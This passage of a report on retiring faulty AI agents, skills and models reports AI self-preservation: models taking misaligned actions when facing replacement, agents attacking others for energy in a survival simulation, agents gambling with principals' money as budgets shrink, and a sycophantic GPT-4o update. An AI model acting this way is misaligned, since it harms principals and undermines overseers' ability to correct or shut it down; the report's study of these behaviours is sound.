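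The alternative is to list only the parents that seem to have mattered, such as the three most similar to the finished text. This makes the lists shorter, but they may omit a record from which the model copied a detail.

The complete list casts a wide net. If an item has *f* parents among the original messages and the operator deletes a random share *p* of all messages, the chance that the item is unaffected is

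(1 − *p*)^*f*

If 1% of messages are deleted, an item written from four messages has a 4% chance of being affected, while one written from 100 has a 63% chance. Ameur and colleagues measured losses of 3.8% for memories written from four messages at a time and 73.0% for summaries of whole sessions, which also drew on earlier summaries. In this case, the memories written from fewer messages needed less clean-up and also led to better answers.

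Skills can be worse than messages in this respect, because one skill may take part in a large share of all runs. If the build skill was in the prompt for 10% of runs and each summary covers ten runs, about 65% of the summaries have it as an ancestor. Most of them probably contain no trace of the fault, so deleting them all would be wasteful. The operator could instead take them out of use and rewrite them from the unaffected records. When Ameur and colleagues did this with their deleted memories, answer quality recovered. This took one model call for each affected session or group of messages.

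Rewriting requires the original records. Lam and colleagues recommend keeping them in a log that the agent can add to but not change, and regularly checking the summaries against it. If each rewrite adds an error of at most *ε*, *T* rewrites can add up to *Tε*. Checking every *N* rewrites limits the total to about *Nε*, plus any error the check fails to correct. This argument is theoretical, and they have not tested it. Such a log conflicts with requests to erase personal data, so an operator may need a way to delete single entries.

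Even a complete record doesn't cover what the model learned in training or a copy that someone exported before the fault was found. If a user repeated the same wrong information in another message, the content derived from that message forms a separate chain.

To trace errors from faulty components, the system should record more than the messages. It should label each memory, summary, cached answer and new skill with the identity and version of the model that wrote it, and of every skill, memory and agent that contributed to the prompt. It has to store these labels when it creates the item, because nobody can later tell from a finished summary what was in the model's prompt.

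## Resistance from agents, users and dependants

An agent may behave differently as its resources run out, while a stored skill or a cached answer does nothing to prevent its removal. Users or other software may also rely on a component so heavily that the operator keeps it or brings it back. This can delay a retirement even when the component has no large balance or weight that must run down first.

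### How a shrinking budget changes an agent's choices

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses an agent that has to stop when its budget reaches zero. Rewards add to the budget and losses reduce it, but the agent can't lose more than it has. It plans perfectly and tries only to maximise its total reward over a fixed number of rounds.

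In their simplest case, the agent chooses between two coins in every round. One always pays 1. The other pays 10 or loses 10, with equal chances, so it is worth nothing on average, and anyone who has to cover all the losses should take the sure 1. But an agent with a budget *b* of 10 or less can lose only *b*. In the last round, the gamble is therefore worth

½ × 10 − ½ × *b* = 5 − *b*/2

The gamble is worth more than 1 to the agent whenever its budget is below 8. With a budget of 1, the gamble is worth 4.5 to the agent. It is still worth nothing overall, because the agent's principal (the person or company it works for) may have to cover the other 9 of any loss.

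If more rounds remain, an agent that goes bankrupt also loses its future earnings. The table shows the expected final balance of an agent that starts with 1 and plays as well as possible after its first choice.

| Rounds left | Takes the sure 1 first | Gambles first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 11 | 10 |

The agent gambles when it has little money and little time, and plays safe when it has little money but a long future.

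Playing safe can also be bad for the principal. In another example, an AI assistant's budget is the user's patience, and a moderately detailed answer is best on average. When patience is low and many turns remain, the assistant keeps asking for more detail, which achieves little but never ends the conversation. With only one turn left, it instead gives an extremely detailed answer, which usually pleases the user but sometimes does serious damage. It gives the moderate answer once the user has enough patience.

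If a loss trigger is used to starve agents, every failing agent goes through a period with a low balance, when its interests are most likely to differ from its principal's. Announcing a deletion can have a similar effect because it shortens the agent's future. In the coin game, an agent with a budget of 1 and ten rounds to play takes the sure coin, but it switches to the gamble if it learns that only three rounds remain. An agent deleted without notice has no time to react in either way.

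Heavier penalties don't solve the problem, because an agent with 1 unit left loses 1 unit whether the penalty is 10 or 1,000. The fines discussed earlier therefore deter only agents that can cover them. Ornia and colleagues show that the principal can instead raise the reward for a safe action, as long as that action can't also produce the bad outcome. In the last round of the coin game, the reward for the safe coin would have to exceed 4.5 for an agent with a budget of 1.

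This assumes that the agent knows its balance and plans around it. Operators can keep balances out of the prompt, but selection may still favour agents that gamble. Suppose a market has one cautious agent and ten gamblers, each with a balance of 1. After one round, the cautious agent has 2, about five gamblers are bankrupt, and the others have 11 each. A rule that copies the richest agent will almost certainly copy a gambler.

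Ornia and colleagues also tried the coin game on five language models, all since superseded, with a budget of $1. When the game had three rounds and the prompt allowed as much thinking as necessary, the three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the gamble, but they took the sure dollar when told to answer quickly. The two models without reasoning took the sure dollar even when allowed to think at length, and so did all five when the game had ten rounds. The check was informal, and the models that gambled were following instructions, since the prompt told them to maximise their expected returns. Still, it suggests that agents that reason better are more likely to exploit a limit on their losses.

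### Language models under scarcity

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language-model agents in a simulated world where they needed energy to stay alive. In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no more to collect. Staying still used 1 unit a step and moving used 2. An agent could share its energy, or kill the other agent and take what it had. The prompt explained these rules but set no goal.

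In a separate test, the researchers told an agent to fetch treasure within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied, and GPT-4o-mini complied half the time. The last column shows how often each model complied when the route crossed poison and the researchers warned in the prompt that stepping on it would kill the agent.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Complied despite the poison |
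|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude, on weak evidence, that models pick up survival instincts from human writing. Five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. The percentages fit six trials per model. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one when the prompt included a sentence saying it was playing a game, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The prompt may also have suggested killing by listing it among a handful of possible actions. Refusing to cross the poison may simply have been sensible, since agents that complied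 got only about half as far as they did on the safe route.

The attacks still matter for systems where agents share resources. An agent that is running out of budget should not be able to take money, computing time or tool access from the others.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that in safety tests, some Claude models took actions Anthropic considered misaligned when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic describes no tests of a gradual loss of resources, and Masumori and Ikegami, who studied scarcity, did not test an announced deletion. The models and situations also differed too much to show which method provokes more resistance.

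### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

Users forced OpenAI to reverse its removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-4o was the default model for most ChatGPT users until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o and seven other models from the app. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI gave no notice period. Each user lost the old models when they received GPT-5, and conversations started with GPT-4o continued in the new model. Developers who used GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface (API) kept it.

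Many users objected to the removal of GPT-4o. One wrote that they relied on it for creative collaboration and emotional nuance, and that GPT-5 felt different enough to affect their work. On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and said the company would watch usage to decide how long to support it. By 12 August, all paying users could select it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

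On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and the company said that newer models offered the warmth and creative support that people had missed. The retirement went ahead on that date, according to the *Model Release Notes*. Business and education customers could still use GPT-4o in their custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular jobs, until 3 April, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

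OpenAI's first attempt was a deletion without warning, which it reversed within days. The second attempt, which it did not reverse, followed six months in which it watched usage fall. This was much like a disuse rule with a person making the final decision. The different outcomes fit the idea that users resist a gradual retirement less. But the second time, users also had some notice and a replacement that OpenAI had adjusted in response to their complaints, so it is unclear from this case how much the slower approach helped.

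The usage figure was low partly because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users, who had to select it, so it doesn't show how many people would have preferred the model. If the 0.1% refers to all of ChatGPT's users, who numbered 700 million a week in August 2025, it still comes to about 700,000 people.

Some users kept fighting GPT-4o's retirement. In their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), #keep4o campaigners accused OpenAI of breaking its promises, including its promise about notice. They were still active eight months after the retirement, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese technology news article by 量子位. OpenAI gave more notice before some later removals from ChatGPT (30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3).

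GPT-4o may have been popular partly because of its faults. OpenAI withdrew one update to it in April 2025 for being too agreeable, and acknowledged that August that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. VentureBeat reported an argument that the campaign to keep GPT-4o was evidence of the problem, because the model catered to people's preferences so well that they resisted its retirement.

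If that is right, a rule based on use would keep a faulty model running for as long as people enjoyed the fault, just as a budget keeps an agent running if it fools its grader. The decision to remove such a model has to be based on harm, but removing it can also cause harm. Willison cites professor Casey Fiesler's concern about the ethics of changing how ChatGPT responds to personal problems, and adds that someone who relies on a model for life advice could suffer from losing it without warning.

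### Keeping a model without offering it to everyone

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it puts into significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons:

- Some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and a less final retirement might give them less cause to.
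- Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable.
- Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic considers the most speculative reason.

Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences it expresses, without promising to act on them. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses were generally neutral about its retirement but included a request for more support for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then published a support page for users changing models.

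A developer can also take a model out of service but keep its weights. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves, so retiring a model saves most of the expense, and storing its weights costs little. The company can then bring the model back if retiring it proves to be a mistake. Anthropic believes that such steps may also reduce resistance from the models themselves, but it reports no test of whether models behave better after learning of its commitment to keep their weights.

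Preserving a model's weights does not help users who have lost access to it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its app and to developers on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes this as an experiment and does not commit the company to doing the same for other models. Such broad access suits a model retired because of cost, but leaving a harmful model open to every subscriber leaves much of the harm in place. Access by request is safer because the operator can limit it to people who study the fault.

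In October 2026, a GPT-4o supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights under a suitable licence, without its training data or methods. 量子位 reports that the supporter argued OpenAI would then no longer need to run the model itself. Publishing the weights would satisfy many users, but once people have copies, OpenAI can't withdraw the model or correct its faults everywhere.

### Software that relies on a component

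Software that depends on a component can stop working when the component is removed. Suppose a release script looks for the finished package in the folder where the outdated build skill puts it. If a maintainer deletes the skill, the builds may start to pass while the releases fail.

A rule that retires unused components won't retire one that other software still calls. If the operator overrides the rule and gradually cuts the component's computing time, the software that depends on it will slow down or fail occasionally. These problems are probably harder to diagnose than a missing component, which usually produces a clear error. Deleting the component with notice avoids this confusing period, but the notice only helps if the people responsible for each dependant hear about it and act.

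Model suppliers' schedules show how much time this can take. OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised versions, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. It may withdraw preview models with only about two weeks' notice. Its list of upcoming shutdowns has 34 entries with dates between 1 December 2026 and 1 April 2027. For example, OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5 from the API on 11 December, six months after announcing the shutdown, and the remaining listed text versions of GPT-4o on 14 January, after three months' notice.

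A schedule like this shows how long a supplier expects customers to need to switch models, but not how many systems break. It also shows that retiring a model shuts down any versions customers have fine-tuned from it, so those customers lose that training and have to find a replacement. OpenAI advises developers to run typical requests through both the old and new models and compare the output, speed and cost before switching.

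Even finding the right retirement date can be difficult. In February 2026, a developer asked on Microsoft Learn (2026), Microsoft's help site, whether a retirement notice also applied to Microsoft's cloud service, because they had to replace the model before a live system went down. The reply gave different dates for ChatGPT (13 February) and the cloud service (31 March). An operator who retires a component should therefore say where it will stop working, as well as when.

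Suppliers can avoid a sudden failure by switching dependants to a replacement automatically. When GPT-4o left ChatGPT, OpenAI moved old conversations and custom GPTs to the closest newer models. This keeps a dependant running, but its behaviour may change without anyone noticing. In the tests of skills across models, the same written skill could help one model and hurt another. Similarly, a custom GPT with instructions written to correct GPT-4o's habits could work worse with a model without those habits. Automatic replacement may be better than an outage for low-risk uses, but where a wrong answer could do serious harm, it is safer for the dependant to stop until somebody has tested the replacement.

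The number of dependants matters as well as the time they have to switch. If a component has 20 dependants, each has a 95% chance of switching before the deadline, and one team's delay doesn't affect another's, the chance that all of them switch in time is about 36%. With 100 dependants it is under 1%. An operator who waits for every dependant to leave may therefore never retire a widely used component, and needs to decide in advance which failures are acceptable.

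Stopping new dependants from appearing makes a component easier to retire. OpenAI is doing this as it winds down the service that lets customers fine-tune its models. On 7 May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it stopped new training jobs for organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027 it will stop new jobs for everyone else. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. This schedule first restricts inactive customers, who are the least likely to object, but active customers will still need a replacement before the final shutdown.

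## Carrying out a retirement in stages

OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service by closing it to new customers months before it cuts off existing ones. The same order suits most faulty components because it leaves the steps that are hard to undo until last. A small fault, such as one wrong line in a skill, rarely needs the full procedure, which has eight steps: stopping new use, revoking credentials and tool access, withholding the component on a sample of tasks and comparing the results, keeping a restorable copy, clearing what the component left behind, erasing it, blocking its return, and watching for recurrence.

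### Stopping the component

The operator stops new use by removing the component from whatever selects it, such as a skill index or a list of agents that accept work. They must also decide whether to let running jobs finish. Cancelling is right if the jobs could do damage, but it can leave changes half made.

*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent may have delegated tasks, scheduled actions or launched programs that keep running after it is stopped. Another program may start a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent, so the operator has to disable that program before stopping the agent. If the agent runs a service that others need, a replacement should take over before the agent stops. Any new activity that traces back to the stopped agent is the warning sign at this step.

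*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that break their limits. It lists collecting evidence ahead of shutting the activity down. Operators can do both quickly if the scaffold saves logs as the agent runs, somewhere the agent can't change them.

Revoking credentials applies mainly to agents and tools, since memory records have none. A stopped agent's keys still work for anyone who has them. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* reports advice from Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket to give each agent its own key. The operator can then see which agent is running up charges and disable its key without cutting off the others.

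When full termination would cause a large loss, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes narrowing the agent's permissions instead. An agent that pays suppliers could lose the right to add new payees but keep paying existing ones. This is safe only if the fault is confined to the actions the operator has blocked.

Delegation makes revocation harder. Suppose a planning agent and a billing agent both send work to the same search agent. If the operator withdraws the planner's permission to delegate and the system cuts off every agent below the planner, the billing agent loses its search. *VERA* (2026) describes a more exact rule, in which the system compares which agents have a chain of permission before and after the change and cuts off only those that lost theirs. Sudden failures in unrelated work suggest that the system cut off too many agents. If requests from the retired agent or its helpers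 still succeed, the revocation is incomplete.

### Testing it and keeping a copy

Once new use has stopped, operators can run the comparison on past tasks in a sandbox, withholding the component at random as TrackRL does. If about 80% of tasks succeed, 200 runs with the component and 200 without it give a standard error of 4 percentage points for the difference in success rate. That is enough to confirm a loss of 12 points but not a loss of 3. When the suspected harm is mild, operators can run the comparison first, while the component is still in service.

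A component can look useless in this test and still be important. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) cut back written skills that models no longer seemed to need. The models still did the tasks well enough, but all of them failed a second test of whether they respected changes to their permissions. Blocking forbidden actions from outside prevented the violations on the test set but made the agents fail too many tasks. Combining both approaches passed, but with no margin. The sample should therefore include tasks where the right response is to refuse or stop.

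The restorable copy should include the component and whatever it needs to run, such as its settings and the version of the model it worked with. Restoring the copy once in a sandbox is worthwhile because an untested backup may not work. Good documentation of this step seems rare. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 public descriptions of agent systems and found that 2 clearly explained recovery or rollback and 38 did so partly, though the systems may have had unpublished controls.

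The operator also has to choose where to keep the copy. Marking the component as retired and leaving it in the live store is convenient but risky. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five agent-memory systems with a revoked policy and its replacement. By default, none enforced the revocation mark. Searches still returned the old policy, ranked it above the new one and led agents to take the unsafe action. If a search of the live system finds the retired component, the simplest remedy is to move the copy to storage that agents can't search. If the component contains personal data that someone has asked to have erased, the operator may not be allowed to keep a copy at all.

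### Clearing up, erasing and watching

The next step is to clear the caches, summaries and other stored items that the component influenced. The operator erases the component itself only afterwards, because its text and records help to identify those items. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats every derived item that the operator can find as part of what needs recovery. The main choice is whether to delete doubtful items or rewrite them from clean records. If the fault reappears in a run that never used the component, something else in the system still carries it.

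*Safe AI Evaluation* notes that shutdown can't necessarily undo a change to another organisation's system or recall information that has left the operator's systems. People may also keep acting on a retired system's output, a risk that *AI Debris* (2026) says remains after the model is removed. If a faulty agent scored loan applications, for example, someone has to review the decisions based on those scores as well as remove the agent.

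The operator can wait to erase the component while checking whether anything still depends on it. A week may be enough for a skill used every day. If month-end or annual work might call the component, waiting until that work has run once without it is safer. A dangerous component should be erased sooner. The operator should list every server, project and backup that holds the component and check each one after erasing it, since one missed copy can bring the fault back.

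Erasing an agent includes erasing its identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that if an operator only revokes a compromised agent's access, the agent may remain registered and trusted by other systems, which leaves a dormant threat. However, investigators may later need to know what the agent did. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) keeps "retired" as a separate state so that audit records survive. An operator can follow both recommendations by removing everything that could still act and keeping the logs of what the agent did.

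An exclusion list can block the component's return, but it should still allow a corrected version. If the list rejects a new component that passes the test the old one failed, it may be too broad. The old name, key or setting should not be reused for something new, because anything that still refers to it will then trigger the wrong component.

The rarer the fault was, the longer the operator needs to watch for it to recur. If it affected one job in 200 and still does, the chance of seeing no case in 600 jobs is about 5%. A week of 50 jobs without a case is weak evidence that the fault is gone. The operator should also log failed attempts to call the removed component, since they reveal systems that nobody knew depended on it.

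### Hard budgets

A component may run for some time before anyone suspects a fault, and it may stay in service for part of this procedure after that. A hard budget, which is a ceiling on money, tokens, time or calls, limits what the component can use in the meantime. The scaffold enforces the ceiling whatever the agent does. Unlike a loss trigger, a hard budget does not depend on results.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with a research system that ran up a bill of $47,000 in late 2025. Two of its four agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification, and the system had no budget limits or live cost monitoring. If the spending was steady, a limit of $100 would have stopped the loop after about 34 minutes.

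A contract in the framework specifies an agent's inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource limits, duration, success criteria and conditions for stopping. It might allow 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5 of spending, and the run ends when the agent reaches any one of these limits. An agent that hands work to others has to divide its own budget among them, so delegation can't raise the total. The list of permitted skills can block actions that spending limits alone would not, such as deleting a database, which can cost less than a cent.

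An agent can exceed a hard token budget because the scaffold receives the token count for a model call only when the call ends. The scaffold can therefore refuse the next call but not interrupt the current one. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, a runaway agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the scaffold halted it.

In another experiment, agents wrote and revised code for 70 programming problems, with and without a contract. The contract allowed 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, while agents without one had no token limit and up to six rounds.

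| | Without contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Standard deviation | about 73,000 | about 3,200 |
| Problems solved | 42 of 70 | 37 of 70 |

The loss of five problems could be chance. The 90% reduction in token use is large, and it must have come from the limit on rounds and from prompts that showed the agents how much of their token budget was left. The 50,000-token ceiling did not produce it, because no run with a contract can have reached that ceiling. A single run that did would have made the standard deviation larger than 3,200. The ceiling guarded against the rare, very long runs that made token use so uneven in the group without contracts.

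Some ordinary products offer similar limits. *Budget*, a documentation page from the software company Docker, describes optional limits on the cost, tokens and working time of a run in its agent tool, with none set by default. A run that exceeds a limit stops at the end of the current turn, and a person has to edit the configuration to raise the limit. Agents that name the same budget share a single allowance, since otherwise an agent could multiply its allowance by creating helpers.

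Microsoft found this problem in TokenOps, its own system for controlling agents' costs. Two agents in one run had a joint limit of $2, but each kept its own count, so together they could have spent $4 without failing a check. Microsoft fixed this by giving them a single shared ledger. Docker's version also has gaps, because a new session starts with a fresh budget and a model without price data adds nothing to the recorded cost. An operator who uses such a model should also set a token limit.

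### Why a spending cap doesn't find the fault

A cap stops whichever run reaches it, and the component that was running may not be the faulty one. In Microsoft's test of TokenOps, researchers gave an agent a search tool that returned garbled results, with text cut off and prices hidden. The agent kept searching until the cap halted it, but the fault was in the tool. When agents share a budget, the cap can even stop an agent that has used none of it. If a research agent has used nearly all of the budget, TokenOps may refuse the first call by the agent that summarises its findings.

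Faults that use few resources never reach a cap. The outdated build skill might fail in seconds, and an agent that leaks customer data may use fewer tokens than one that protects it. Docker's evaluation records keep spending and correctness separate for a similar reason. A run can be marked both "passed" and over budget, because a budget stop does not change the test result.

Spending records can still help with diagnosis. TokenOps labels every call with its run, agent and step, so an operator can see if one search step used most of the money. They can then withhold the search tool or replace its results with clean ones and rerun the task. Microsoft reports that its controls cut the average cost of 27 test runs from $0.068 to $0.014 and raised the number that finished under the cap from 18 to 26. The system does not check whether an answer is right.

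### OpenAI's reversal of a sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o before it had worked out exactly what was wrong. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they made the model too eager to please. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

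Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's automated tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. The company launched the update.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
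| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | It starts restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | It publishes its second, more detailed report |

OpenAI made its first correction, a change to the system prompt, about three days after the release began, and full restoration took about five. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, so OpenAI could change it much faster than the model. This change reduced the harm while the company prepared the rollback. OpenAI spread the rollback over a day to keep the service stable, which suggests that a company cannot instantly return to an earlier model even when it has a copy ready.

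The rollback removed the whole update, including any parts that were sound. This was reasonable, since finding the harmful combination of changes first would have left the model in use for longer. OpenAI blamed the problem partly on a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A rule that cut off resources based on those ratings would probably have favoured the faulty version.

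In its first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned to let users choose among several default personalities. Under the launch process described in the second report, behavioural problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality can now block a launch even when user trials look good. OpenAI was also adding tests for sycophancy, planned to have volunteers try some updates early, and said it would announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

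### Knight Capital's unused code

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of a component it had stopped using nine years earlier. This account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. Knight stopped using one part, called Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where other code could still call it. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the router and did not test Power Peg again.

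In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. It was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

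Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders that Knight had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. While the system was still trading, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven good servers. The old code was still present on those servers, so they started Power Peg too.

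The Knight account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit that might have helped, but it wasn't connected to the router, so the orders continued. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges.

The Power Peg case shows how a component can become more dangerous while nobody uses it, because the system around it changes and nobody tests the two together. The same could happen to a retired skill file that an agent can still open, or to an idle agent that still has valid keys. The comparison is weaker for behaviours in model weights, which have no flag to check and no file to delete. Power Peg also contained no AI, so the case isn't evidence of how often dormant AI components come back or how they behave when they do.

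A rule that erased code after a year of disuse would have removed Power Peg by 2004, so the case is not an argument against starvation either. Knight's mistake was to stop using the component but leave it callable, and its later attempt to delete the code failed because it was incomplete. The failed repair also shows why operators should test a rollback before they need it, since removing the newest change is safe only if the version underneath still works.

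### Where to start

The table lists a recommended first step. "Easy" reversal means that operators can quickly restore the component and that little goes wrong while it is unavailable. The recommendations are judgements that nobody has tested against alternatives. For close cases, the break-even calculation is better if operators can estimate the costs.

| Harm if the fault is real | Evidence of fault | Reversal | First step |
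|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Strong | Easy or hard | Stop all use and revoke access immediately |
| Severe | Weak | Easy | Stop all use, then test in a sandbox |
| Severe | Weak | Hard | Remove the permissions that could do serious harm, then test |
| Mild | Strong | Easy | Repair the component, or stop new use if that fails |
| Mild | Strong | Hard | Make a restorable copy and test it |
| Mild | Weak | Easy | Withhold it on a sample of tasks |
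| Mild | Weak | Hard | Keep it in use under a hard budget and collect evidence |

A mildly outdated skill usually belongs in the fourth row. The build log proves the fault, and version control makes any change easy to undo, so the maintainer should correct the version number and rebuild. If the new version still fails, they can take the skill out of the index and continue from there.

If logs show an agent sending customer records to an outside address, the first row applies. The operator should revoke the agent's keys and network access, cancel its scheduled work and keep the logs. Whether these steps can be reversed hardly matters, because every further minute may expose more people and nobody can retrieve the data already sent. If the only evidence is unusually heavy traffic and a hospital depends on the agent, the third row fits better, and the operator could block outgoing transfers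 while someone investigates.

When a memory may be wrong, the row that applies depends on what the memory is about. If an agent remembers that a customer prefers invoices by email, a mistake would do little harm and the sixth row applies, though asking the customer would be quicker than running a test. If it remembers that a patient has no allergies, the second row applies, and the agent should stop using the record until someone has checked it.
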